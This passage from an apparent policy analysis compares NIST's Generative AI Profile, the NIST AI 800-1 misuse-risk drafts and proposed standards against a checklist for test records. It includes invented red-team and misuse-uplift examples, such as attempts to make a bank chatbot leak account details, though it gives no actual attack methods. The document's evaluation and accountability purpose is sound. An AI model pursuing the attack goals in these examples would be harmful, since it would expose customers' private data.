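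NIST says organizations "should" follow the rules for research on human subjects in all these exercises, and mentions informed consent and payment. "Should" is stronger than the "can" and "may" used in much of the appendix, but the whole appendix is voluntary.

### The profile against the record checklist

| Checklist point | Nearest action in the profile | Compared with the Playbook |
|---|---|---|
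| Exact system and version | GV-1.6-003: versions of underlying models | More exact, but in an inventory of systems |
| Test items and their source | MS-2.9-002: evaluation data | About the same |
| Prompts and tools | MG-3.2-002: how the firm adapted a model, including document retrieval | Slightly more exact on tools; nothing on benchmark prompts |
| Sampling settings and number of trials | None | No better |
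| Grading method | MS-2.8-002: instructions to annotators | More exact |
| Results with uncertainty | MS-2.13-001: statistical variance | Less exact, because the Playbook names methods |
| Known limits, including overlap with training data | MS-2.11-001: limits of benchmarks and data overlap | More exact, but under fairness and bias |
| Who tested and when | MS-1.3-003: people running feedback exercises are not the model's developers | About the same; no name or date |

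The profile's clearest improvements are on versions, grading and data overlap, but NIST put two of them where a tester might not look. Model versions are listed in a firm's inventory of AI systems, which may have no link to its test results. The action on data overlap is under Measure 2.11, which covers fairness and bias. An engineer testing a model's arithmetic has little reason to read that section, although overlap inflates arithmetic scores as easily as fairness scores.

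The gap on prompts is harder to excuse, because NIST warns about prompt sensitivity in the appendix. None of its actions covers saving the prompts used in an ordinary benchmark test, or recording the number of trials. Firms A and B from the earlier comparison could both follow all seven actions on test records without revealing that A's model had five tries at each question and B's had one.

Elsewhere in the profile, GV-4.3-002 suggests a minimum set of fields for reports of incidents, meaning cases in which an AI system contributed to harm. The fields are system ID, title, reporter, system or source, data reported, date, description, impacts, and the stakeholders affected. A similar list for tests would have included the system, tester and date that Measure 2.1 lacks.

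### From the draft to the final version

NIST lists 82 submissions on the draft. They came from developers such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, AI safety groups such as METR and Apollo Research, trade associations, universities and private individuals. In the final profile, NIST acknowledges public comments in general terms but does not match its changes to particular requests, so linking a change to a request is partly guesswork.

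The most visible change was in length. The draft had more than 400 actions, according to JD Supra, and the final version has about half as many. The shorter list probably helped companies that found the draft unwieldy. *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile* (Gamboa, 2024) had suggested ways to make the draft more usable for enterprises.

NIST also regrouped some of the risks. The draft's "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" risk included public exposure to hate speech, according to Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles*. In the final version, NIST moved hateful content into the same category as dangerous and violent content. The remaining risk became "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", and its definition mentions discrimination and "incorrect presumptions about performance". The second phrase is relevant to testing because an overall score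 can hide poor results in one language or for one group.

Several groups worried about how the profile would fit with the AI RMF. CDT had warned in February 2024, before the draft, that a separate framework for generative AI could fragment risk management. EPIC (2024) wanted NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of the general ones. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, asked for alignment with the AI RMF and for new terms in the glossary (PSC, 2024). The final profile keeps its own list of risks but links each to the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST put off the glossary but promised to publish one online.

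The software industry association SIIA (2024) asked NIST to clarify the draft's scope, because many of its actions suited foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) better than other generative AI. It also questioned whether Biden's term "dual-use foundation model" covered every foundation model. In the final version, NIST states that "generative AI" generally means generative foundation models, and calls dual-use models a subcategory of foundation models. But NIST's quotation of Biden's definition leaves out the part about serious risks to security, so a reader could still think that any sufficiently large, general model is dual-use.

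BSA (2024) asked NIST to match its recommendations to each organization's role. In the final text, NIST notes that some actions for developers may not be relevant to the firms that deploy their systems, but leaves each organization to work out which ones apply. BSA also wanted NIST to acknowledge that keeping documentation for a long time creates privacy problems. The final version suggests a retention policy for the history of TEVV (GV-1.5-003), which improves on Measure 2.1, but it sets no period and does not tag the action with data privacy. BSA's concern was reasonable, because the log of a successful red-teaming exercise at the bank could contain the same account details that the exercise was meant to protect.

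## The draft guidance on misuse of foundation models, 2024 to 2025

President Biden's 2023 order also required guidelines for red-teaming. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in 2025, wrote them as NIST AI 800-1 and widened the subject to how developers can anticipate, measure, reduce and disclose the risk that people will deliberately misuse a powerful AI model. The first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* came out in July 2024, the month of the order's deadline. The second followed on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office.

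These drafts specify what to document about a test more precisely than the AI RMF or the Generative AI Profile does. They are also voluntary, and CAISI added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence of the second draft.

### The models and risks in scope

Both drafts take their definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from the order. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and works in many contexts. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. A model that meets these criteria still counts if it has safeguards against dangerous requests.

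The condition about dangerous tasks is awkward because a developer cannot tell whether a new model performs well at them without testing it. Some testing therefore has to happen before the developer knows whether the testing guidance applies. CAISI's partial answer is for the developer to estimate the new model's capabilities before training, using "proxy models", which are released models with similar capabilities.

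The term "foundation model" can also mislead, because its meaning differs between NIST documents. The Generative AI Profile treats dual-use models as a subcategory of foundation models, but the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 uses "foundation model" as short for "dual-use foundation model". The draft's glossary limits that usage to its own guidelines.

CAISI leaves out accidents and smaller specialized models, although it acknowledges that people can misuse those models too. The second draft also puts more weight on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people could already do. Suppose fraudsters can write a convincing letter in French 80% of the time with a new model and 70% of the time with a free translation program, so the model adds 10 percentage points. A test record needs that baseline, because the 80% alone would make the model look far more dangerous than it is.

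### Seven objectives and their documentation lists

The second draft has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of releasing the model.
5. Mitigate that risk before release.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organization manages misuse risk.

Each objective has two to five practices. Each practice comes with recommendations for carrying it out and a list headed "Documentation". The lists for the 20 practices have 36 entries in total.

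CAISI's draft names the documents to produce, such as a list of threats or a description of a red team, so an auditor could ask for each one by name and see whether it exists. The AI RMF, the Playbook and the Profile have nothing quite like this. Measure 2.1 of the AI RMF is a single sentence, and the Profile's documentation actions are scattered among its 212 actions. The Playbook comes closest because it attaches documentation questions to each subcategory, but a firm could answer "partly" when asked "to what extent" it has documented its testing.

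### Recording what a model can do

Practice 4.1 covers tests of a model's capabilities before release. CAISI's second draft has three entries under "Documentation".

The first is a list of the tasks that the developer used to evaluate each "threat profile", with the results and a representative subset of the data. A threat profile describes who might misuse the model, what they would try to do, how the model would help and how harm would follow. For example, a profile might describe a small group of fraudsters who use the model to write letters that appear to come from a bank. Sorting results by threat profile lets readers see if the developer identified a threat but did not test for it, which a plain list of tests might not show.

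The second is a description of each evaluation's method "in enough detail to reproduce it". CAISI gives five examples of what to describe:

- how the testers collected the data
- how they preprocessed it, for instance by removing duplicate questions
- the prompts
- the inference parameters, which are settings for running the model, such as how much randomness to allow
- the evaluator models, which presumably means the models that grade the answers, though CAISI does not define the term

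The standard matters more than these examples of it. CAISI does not mention the number of trials, but a description that omits it will often fail the standard. For example, firm A in the earlier comparison gave its model five tries at each question and reported 75%. A laboratory that followed A's description but allowed one try would score about 24%, and both would know that the description was incomplete. Measure 2.1 has no such test of whether a record is good enough.

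The third entry is an analysis of how the tasks relate to the capabilities and misuse risks that the developer identified, including uncertainties and limitations. CAISI points out that harm often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Suppose graders find 60% of the model's fraudulent letters convincing. Fraudsters would still need names, addresses and somewhere to receive the money. The 60% measures only how convincing the letters are, so the developer has to explain what it implies about the risk of fraud.

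The first two entries conflict, because another laboratory cannot fully reproduce a test from a subset of its questions. If the firm shared a random 20 of its 100 questions, the score on those 20 would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a laboratory could easily get 65% or 85% even if the original 75% was correct. It could check the method but hardly the result. There are still good reasons to withhold questions. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, and some questions about dangerous tasks are dangerous themselves.

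CAISI makes eight recommendations for carrying out the tests, and some would improve the record if the documentation list repeated them. One is to avoid overlap between training and test data, and to measure any that remains. Another is to get the best performance out of the model by adjusting prompts, adding software around it or training it further.

The second recommendation addresses an incentive peculiar to misuse testing. Developers usually want a high score, but here they want a low one, so they have reason not to push the model very hard. A tester who only asks for a letter might get a convincing one 30% of the time, while a tester who supplies examples and asks for revisions might get one 60% of the time. Determined fraudsters would behave like the second tester. CAISI recommends that developers allow for any gap between the testers' effort and an attacker's when they interpret the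 results. The documentation list for Practice 4.1 does not include the testers' time or budget, so a reader would have to guess the gap from the prompts.

### Recording a red-team exercise

The list for Practice 4.2, on red-teaming a model's safeguards, does include the effort put into testing. For each exercise, the developer describes the risks it was meant to address and the red team's assigned goal, composition, expertise, resources, level of access and time. Access can range from using a public chatbot to working directly with the model's code and parameters. The developer also summarizes the results at a high level, including how far the team succeeded and how its members interpreted the outcome.

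Under the Profile's action on red-teaming instructions, the bank that hired 20 people to attack its chatbot would save only the instructions it gave them. Under Practice 4.2, it would also record, for example, that the 20 were students with no security training, had one afternoon, and used the chatbot as ordinary customers do. Readers would then know that the exercise is poor evidence of what skilled attackers could do.

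The number of attempts is still missing from the list, although a reader could now estimate it. If each of the 20 people worked for four hours and made an attempt every ten minutes, they made 480 attempts. If none caused a leak, the calculation used earlier for 300 attempts gives an upper limit of about 0.6% per attempt. The bank could make this estimate unnecessary by counting the attempts.

The table compares both lists with the record checklist.

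| Checklist point | In the lists for Practices 4.1 and 4.2 | Still unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system and version | Level of access for red teams | Version |
| Test items and their source | Tasks, a subset of the data, collection methods | The full set of items |
| Prompts and tools | Prompts | Tools the model used |
| Sampling settings and number of trials | Inference parameters | Number of trials or attempts |
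| Grading method | Evaluator models | Instructions to human graders |
| Results with uncertainty | Results; uncertainty about what they imply for misuse | Statistical uncertainty in the score |
| Known limits, including overlap with training data | Limitations of the tasks | Measured overlap |
| Who tested and when | Red team's composition and expertise | Testers in Practice 4.1; dates |

Read strictly, "enough detail to reproduce it" would require several of the items missing from the last column, including the version, the tools and the number of trials. It would not require the date, the testers' names or the statistical uncertainty, because a laboratory can repeat a test without them.

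### Classifying a measurement with Appendix C

The second draft has a new appendix that sorts tests by five characteristics. CAISI says the categories are not exhaustive and expects them to change as the science develops.

In an invented study of bicycle repair, 80 adults who have never repaired a bicycle each try to fix one with slipping gears. Half, chosen at random, can ask a chatbot for help, and the other half have a printed manual. A repair counts as successful if the bicycle then shifts through every gear. Thirty of the 40 people with the chatbot succeed, compared with 18 of the 40 with the manual.

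| Characteristic | Categories in Appendix C | The bicycle study |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Questions and answers; the same with tools; computer; human interaction; physical; simulated | Physical |
| Grading | Known correct answer; rubric; effect on the environment | Effect on the environment |
| Model's involvement | Fully autonomous system; person working with an AI system ("uplift study") | Uplift study |
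| Conclusion | Absolute performance; performance relative to another model or a human baseline | Relative to people with a manual |
| Closeness to the real task | Close match; safe proxy; subtask; requires similar capabilities; simpler than the real task | Close match, for home repairs |

Some of these choices are arguable. CAISI's physical category includes a model that advises a person on a laboratory procedure, although exchanging messages with the chatbot also sounds like "human interaction". The comparison with the manual supports the relative conclusion that the chatbot raised the success rate by 30 percentage points. The study could also support the absolute conclusion that 75% of beginners can fix their gears with this chatbot, if the participants and bicycles resemble those in ordinary homes.

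Closeness depends on what the study is evidence for. If someone cited the bicycle study as evidence that beginners could repair a car with the chatbot's help, the study would drop to "requires similar capabilities". CAISI designed this part of the scheme for misuse, where testing the real task may be dangerous or illegal and evaluators have to use a substitute. It advises using distantly related tasks only where a large error is acceptable.

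Tasks in the "simpler than" category are informative mainly when people fail them. If a chatbot's users cannot tighten a loose bolt, they probably cannot rebuild an engine either, but success with the bolt would be little evidence that they can. CAISI applies this logic when it advises starting with inexpensive tests, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and moving to more precise, more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk.

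The scheme identifies what kind of claim a test can support, while the rest of the record covers the test's quality. A bicycle study with eight participants would get the same five labels as one with 80. CAISI covered uplift studies in more detail in a separate draft, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The documentation list for Practice 4.1 does not include the classification. Adding it seems worthwhile, since five short labels would help readers avoid mistaking a score on exam questions for a measure of real-world harm.

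### Who sees the records

The records under Practices 4.1 and 4.2 may stay within the company, but Practice 7.1 calls for developers to regularly publish transparency reports on misuse risks and how they assess and manage them. CAISI recommends that the reports include the methods and results of evaluations before and after release, in as much detail as developers can disclose without endangering public safety. The reports would also cover the safeguards, relevant information about the training data, and how the organization makes its decisions. CAISI recommends updating them regularly, for example with each major version of the model.

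The only entry in the documentation list for Practice 7.1 is "A public transparency report." Only the recommendations describe what the report should contain, so a developer that published a vague two-page report would have the listed document.

Under Practice 7.2, developers share more with others in the supply chain, including other developers and companies that build on their models. CAISI recommends that they share at least as much detail as the documentation lists contain, "as appropriate", and notes that some details of threats may be too sensitive to circulate widely. A bank that buys access to a model might therefore receive the full description of an evaluation, while the bank's customers see only the public report.

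Practice 6.3 has an unusual entry, marked "for internal use", in which the developer summarizes possible limitations of its evaluations and safeguards, possible deficiencies in its risk management, and any errors it has found in its earlier disclosures. An honest list could be more informative than the public report, which is probably why CAISI did not suggest publishing it. Employees may write more candidly about a weak test if they do not expect a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer to read it.

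CAISI's definitions weaken all these lists. "Documentation" means examples of information that "could demonstrate" whether and how a developer carried out a practice, for internal records or for sharing. The practices are also examples, which organizations apply as they consider appropriate and proportionate to the risk. A developer might share sensitive details only with national security authorities.

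A developer may also use a different practice, in which case CAISI suggests documenting it in similar detail and explaining why it works at least as well. This is a sensible compromise between flexibility and detail. The firm with the three-line test record could defend it under the AI RMF by pointing to the general wording of Measure 2.1. Under NIST AI 800-1, it would have to argue that three lines are similar in detail to a reproducible description, which is much harder. But nobody is responsible for assessing that argument, and the firm could decide not to use the guidance.

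### What changed between the drafts

The second draft is more specific about capability tests and, in several places, less demanding about red teams and accountability.

| Record | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | "Relevant" measurements, under Practice 1.3 | Results of each listed test, under Practice 4.1 |
| Method of each evaluation | Enough detail to reproduce it | The same, with five examples |
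| Link between tests and risks | Includes the chance that the test is harder than the real task | Includes uncertainties and limitations generally |
| Comparison with a proxy model in place of direct testing | Model used, evidence that the two are comparable, its risk assessment, other differences | Not listed; forecasts before training name the proxy and expected differences |
| Purpose of a red-team exercise | Goal | Goal and the risks it addresses |
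| Red-team results | Results at varying levels of access | High-level summary and the team's feedback |
| Red team's strategies | Summary | Not listed |
| Unacceptable levels of risk | Thresholds | Criteria for choosing safeguards and other mitigations |

Listing the results with the tests was an obvious fix. The July 2024 draft listed "relevant" capability measurements under Practice 1.3, next to the developer's earlier forecasts, and did not list results under Practice 4.1. A developer could therefore have fully documented its tasks, data and methods but left out a worrying score by deciding it was not relevant.

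The removal of the red team's strategies from the January 2025 list matters because a red team's failure is stronger evidence that a model resists misuse if its members tried 40 different approaches than if they repeated the same request in different words. A developer following the list could still include the strategies among the "other relevant" characteristics of the exercise, but it would have to think of doing so.

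CAISI also softened two recommendations about red teams. The first draft advised developers to rely on outside experts who were meaningfully independent. In the second, independence is one of several factors to consider when choosing a team. The first draft also advised developers to define the period for which the results should hold, a useful precaution because ways around safeguards spread once somebody publishes them. The second draft retains the concern about published workarounds but drops the advice to define a period.

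The change to thresholds affects how people interpret the results. A developer can commit itself before testing by writing down that it will not release a model if more than 20% of its fraudulent letters are convincing. Without a threshold, it can get a result of 30% and then decide that this is tolerable. The January 2025 lists include the developer's basis for deciding that a release was within its risk tolerance, but the developer can write that explanation after the tests.

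The stated purpose of Practice 7.2 also changed, from accountability in July 2024 to advancing the science of AI safety in January 2025. In July 2024, CAISI recommended that the recipients of information be independent of the developer's work on the model and able to disclose deficiencies publicly. It dropped the recommendation about independent recipients in January 2025.

The second draft adds a recommendation, under Practice 1.3, that developers document how past risk predictions compared with the actual impact of proxy models, where that information is relevant and accessible. This partly fills a gap in the Generative AI Profile, which has no action on recording how test results compare with performance in use. For example, if a company predicted that an earlier model would cause a large increase in fraud and none followed, it should be less confident in its next prediction.

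### Responses to the drafts

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, submitted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

SIIA, the software industry association, raised the objection most relevant to test records. It wanted CAISI to recognize how limited current methods of measuring misuse risk are, to give technical guidance where it existed, and to label practices "aspirational" where no such guidance existed. SIIA also complained that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

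CAISI partly accommodated SIIA. In the second draft, it describes its approaches as "still nascent", writes that best practices for evaluating capabilities "remain in flux", and recommends that developers take the immaturity of some methods into account. It also added Appendix C, which NIST says should make the guidelines easier to act on. But CAISI did not label individual practices as aspirational. It also changed its definition of an objective from an "aspirational outcome" in July 2024 to a "target outcome" in January 2025, though it acknowledges in a footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science.

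SIIA was right that measurement methods are immature. The critical step in Practice 4.1 is inferring real-world risk from a test result, and CAISI offers no formula for it. Two careful developers could look at the same 60% for fraudulent letters and reach different conclusions about whether to release the model. But immature methods are a poor reason to record less. A report can simply name a method that laboratories agree on, but without such agreement, readers need the prompts, settings and grading rules to know what the number means. An "aspirational" label would make sense for a claim that misuse risk is under control, but any developer that runs a test can record how it did so.

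Other groups were more favorable. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, praised the first draft's "proactive best practices" in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It also asked for a distinction between predictable and context-dependent risks, attention to systems in which several AI agents interact, and a mechanism for reporting misuse after release. CAISI had already recommended that developers send reports of misuse to incident databases, and it kept that recommendation in the second draft.

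The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, submitted a detailed response in September 2024. It later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. NIST lists better guidance for developers of open models as one of the main changes in the second draft. Once others have downloaded an open model's parameters, its developer has few ways to monitor misuse or withdraw the model.

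The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the guidance structured and pragmatic in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). It welcomed the advice for other companies in the supply chain and the greater detail on timelines, some of which matched its earlier suggestions. Neither the center nor the AI Alliance is a neutral judge of changes it had asked for, but their approval suggests that CAISI revised the draft in response to comments from groups with different priorities.

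The second comment period ran until March 15, 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), the digital rights group that had commented on the Generative AI Profile, submitted comments. So did two organizations with security interests, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (*NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2025) and the Institute for Security and Technology (*Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, 2025).

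### No final version by December 2026

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of NIST AI 800-1 by early December 2026, almost 21 months after the second comment period closed. NIST (2026) still included the second draft in a list of current drafts dated March 2. The list is weak evidence on its own, because it also includes the July 2024 draft, which the second draft replaced.

A developer that claims to follow "NIST AI 800-1" could therefore mean either the first or the second draft. Under the first, a customer can expect a summary of the red team's strategies, but only the capability measurements that the developer considers relevant. Under the second, the customer can expect results for every listed test but may never learn what the red team tried.

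## The 2025 change of policy and the drafts for formal standards

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation ended Biden's instructions to NIST but left the resulting guidance in place. The AI RMF did not depend on the order, because Congress had asked for it in 2020. The Generative AI Profile and the misuse drafts came from the order, but developers could still choose whether to use them.

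Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, the same month. The order gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025). It also called for an immediate review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, a passage reprinted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. NIST still listed the second misuse draft as current in March 2026, so the review had evidently not led NIST to withdraw it.

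The US AI Safety Institute looked less secure. Fortune (2025) noted in February that revoking the order had not abolished the institute, but still described it as finished. Other outlets had just reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the change as a shift away from "safety" and toward rapid development. CAISI stayed inside NIST, and slides from NIST (2025) describe it as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

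CAISI also continued its testing. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's automated tests of general capabilities, its tests for dangerous capabilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and its work on attacks that hijack AI agents. CAISI had also begun evaluating Chinese models, including whether they repeat Communist Party talking points. Its agreements with leading developers give it access to models before release but provide for results to be shared confidentially, so a customer may never see the records of those tests.

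NIST also renamed the institute's consortium of outside organizations. The National (2026) reported that the consortium would focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation. Neither body's new name included "Safety", but measurement remained a large part of their work.

### The AI Action Plan and the AI RMF revision

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The plan contains over 90 recommended actions for federal agencies, and NIST counts more than 25 that name it. Two of them are the most relevant to test records.

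One task for NIST is to publish guidelines and resources that help federal agencies run their own evaluations of AI systems. NIST presents its draft practices for benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, as part of its response. The task does not by itself require agencies to follow NIST's guidance.

The other is to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST has placed a notice above the online framework saying that a revision is in progress, and in March 2026 it listed the revision among its future work. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have released a new text, so version 1.0 remains the one to use.

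How much the deletions will affect Measure depends on what counts as a "reference". The clearest target is Govern 3, which is outside Measure and deals with workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The wording within Measure is less direct.

| Subject to remove | Parts of the guidance it could affect | Possible loss from test records |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Measure 2.11 on fairness and bias; Playbook advice under 2.9 on error rates for demographic groups | Results for separate groups |
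| Climate change | Measure 2.12 on environmental impact, and the Playbook entry for it | Assessments of environmental impact |
| Misinformation | No Measure subcategory names it; the Generative AI Profile covers the related risk of disinformation | Probably little in Measure itself |

On a narrow reading, NIST would delete only the listed words and close equivalents. The framework's executive summary would need no changes, because it discusses the environment, sustainability and "inequitable" outcomes without using any of the listed terms. On a broad reading, NIST would remove those ideas too, and could delete Measure 2.11 and 2.12 entirely. If it deleted both, Measure would have 20 subcategories, 13 of which mention documentation, and the number that call for documented "results" would fall from two to one.

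Measure 2.11 matters for accuracy as well as for social policy. Suppose a lender's model is right for 90% of 800 applicants from one region and 60% of 200 applicants from another. Its overall accuracy is 84%, which hides the poor performance in the second region. If the lender records the results for each region separately, it can see where to look for the fault.

The broad reading could also do unintended harm. The Generative AI Profile's best action on benchmark scores, which is to document overlap between test items and training data, is listed under Measure 2.11. The Action Plan does not name the profile, but if NIST removed the subcategory and then revised the profile to match, it would have to move that action or lose it.

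### The change from "AI" to "SI"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official communications and non-statutory documents. Existing laws keep their wording. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline at November 28.

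NIST acted quickly. Its main topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a modification date of September 30, the day after the order. But the menu on that page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework", and NIST has kept "AI" in the names of programs such as Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA).

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI's new name. It describes the center's role in almost the same words as the June 2025 slides, but replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems". A news item there about a Chinese model still uses "CAISI".

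On some pages, NIST changed the vocabulary without revising the content. Its page on measurement now describes the fingerprint-matching systems of the 1960s as "SI", but still refers to "the new US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", which had been renamed more than a year earlier. The new term can mislead because NIST uses it for any AI system, including a spam filter, while "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella explains.

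Document numbers have begun to change as well. In August 2026, the TEVV-Athlon draft was still numbered "NIST AI 200-2", according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The draft on attacks against machine-learning systems that NIST released on November 9 is "NIST SP 2400-102e2026", whereas the 2025 edition was "NIST AI 100-2e2025". The new draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents, but a change in content is a normal reason for a new edition. Anyone searching for NIST's guidance now has to try both terms and both kinds of number.

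### From an outline to a formal standard

NIST announced its zero drafts project in March 2025, two months after the revocation. People involved in AI standards had told the agency that they needed some standards urgently and wanted a wider range of experts to help write them. These aims conflict because consensus takes longer with more people. NIST tries to resolve this by gathering opinions before the formal process starts, so that a standards committee begins with a nearly complete text.

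A zero draft goes through these steps:

1. NIST proposes topics, and the public comments on which ones to choose and how broad they should be.
2. NIST publishes an outline of a possible standard.
3. The public comments by email or at listening sessions, which outside organizations can host.
4. NIST writes a full draft and revises it after further comments.
5. NIST submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in the international subcommittee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.
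6. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and the subcommittee accepts it, national delegations negotiate the text. They can change anything in it.

NIST offered four topics and chose two, TEVV and the documentation of AI datasets and models. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists NIST's renamed AI consortium among the project's sources of advice.

| Stage | TEVV | Datasets and models |
|---|---|---|
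| Outline | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Comments on the outline due | September 12, 2025 | October 17, 2025 |
| First full draft | None by July 30, 2026 | July 2026 |
| Comments on the full draft due | Not applicable | September 16, 2026 |

The documentation draft is the first full text from the project. NIST has said the next revision may be the final one. At the end of July 2026, neither text had reached step 5. The TEVV-Athlon draft covers a similar subject, but it is a separate NIST guideline and does not fill the gap in the table.

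### The proposed standard on TEVV

In the TEVV outline, NIST proposes a framework for designing evaluations. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025) dates the outline to July 29. NIST does not plan to prescribe methods, because it considers the field too changeable, but an appendix would describe common methods and their strengths and weaknesses.

NIST sets out the decisions that would go into a test plan but does not give a template for one. An organization first establishes its objectives, with input from the people affected. It turns these into requirements, then into measurable characteristics, and chooses methods that fit its budget and skills. It also ensures that the assessors have enough resources and independence. The plan may also need repeat evaluations.

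The bank with the customer-service chatbot might start with the objective "the chatbot is secure". One requirement could be that the chatbot never reveals account details to the wrong person, and the measure could be the number of leaks in 300 attempts. NIST warns that an organization that tests only the model has not tested the security of the whole system. If the chatbot fetches account details from a database, the bank needs to test that connection too.

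NIST is more specific about the report. The documentation should explain how the evaluators set their objectives, how they defined and measured each characteristic, whether they followed suitable procedures, and how the results may change over time or in other conditions. Readers should also learn:

- what the evaluators could and could not measure
- how accurate, generalizable and uncertain the results are
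- which features of the setting affected the outcome
- why the evaluators made certain choices, such as putting one objective ahead of another

NIST wants methodology sections for AI to contain more discussion of choices and reasons than other fields may need. This would help readers interpret firm A's 75%. The outline does not mention the number of trials, but a firm that explained how it measured "percentage correct" could hardly leave out that it allowed five tries.

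The list is still a poor substitute for named fields. It covers uncertainty and limits well but omits the system's version, the prompts, the grading rule and the testers' names, so two conscientious firms could produce reports that are hard to compare. A full draft could fix this by adding a few basic fields. Since the outline already calls for documented procedures, this would not commit NIST to any particular method.

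### The proposed standard on datasets and models

NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) has a template for models and another for datasets. The model template has eight fields, covering identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. The dataset template has six. An appendix breaks each field into smaller ones, which NIST labels as examples.

The main evaluation field should describe the protocols and datasets the developer used, the results, and any analysis of risks and impacts. This improves on Measure 2.1, which does not mention results. The table below includes the more detailed fields from the appendix.

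| Checklist point | Fields in the September 2025 outline |
|---|---|
| Exact system and version | Model version and release date |
| Test items and their source | Link to documentation for each evaluation dataset |
| Prompts and tools | None |
| Sampling settings and number of trials | None |
| Grading method | Metrics, but nothing on how graders apply them |
| Results with uncertainty | Results overall and broken down; confidence intervals |
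| Known limits, including overlap with training data | Factors that limit performance; no field for overlap |
| Who tested and when | Timing and frequency of evaluations; no field for the tester |

The outline puts the version and the results in the same document, unlike the Generative AI Profile. It also calls for "disaggregated" results, meaning results broken down into parts, which would reveal the lender's 60% accuracy in one region. NIST published the outline about two months after the Action Plan, so it evidently saw no conflict between the plan and disaggregated results. It could use similarly neutral wording in the revised AI RMF.

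The missing fields are the ones that matter most for language models. NIST knew the list was incomplete. It ended the appendix's evaluation section with a placeholder, "[Other TEVV fields?]", and asked reviewers what to put there. Prompts, trials and the grading method would be good candidates.

The templates are also limited to public documentation, and NIST expects internal records to be more thorough. It advises developers to leave out private and proprietary information, which is reasonable for customer data, but developers could also use this advice as an excuse to omit an embarrassing method. The templates cover models and datasets but not complete AI systems, so the bank could receive excellent documentation for the model it bought and still have no template for its own chatbot, with its filters, instructions and database.

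NIST kept the basic approach in its July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), the draft offers templates for comparable documentation, especially to organizations that lack the resources to design their own. NIST describes the draft's contents as fields that "should or could" be included.

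### "Shall", "should" and "can"

That choice of verb decides what an assessor can check. In international standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which is stronger than the recommendation in "should" or the mere possibility in "can". Imagine three versions of the same sentence:

- "The report shall state the number of trials per item." A firm that leaves out the number does not conform to the standard.
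- "The report should state the number of trials per item." A firm can leave it out and still conform, though a customer may ask why.
- "The report can state the number of trials per item." The firm has nothing to explain.

In the September 2025 outline, NIST writes that organizations "should" use the templates and provide all fields. It asked reviewers how strong this wording ought to be, and mentioned "should consider" and "shall consider" as softer options. "Shall consider" requires only consideration, so a firm could comply by discussing whether to publish the number of trials and deciding not to.

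Changing one verb would not be enough either, because the field descriptions suggest that organizations "might" provide "any subset" of the listed details. If the final standard required every field but kept those descriptions, a developer could fill in the evaluation field and still leave out the confidence intervals. A useful requirement would need "shall" next to each essential detail.

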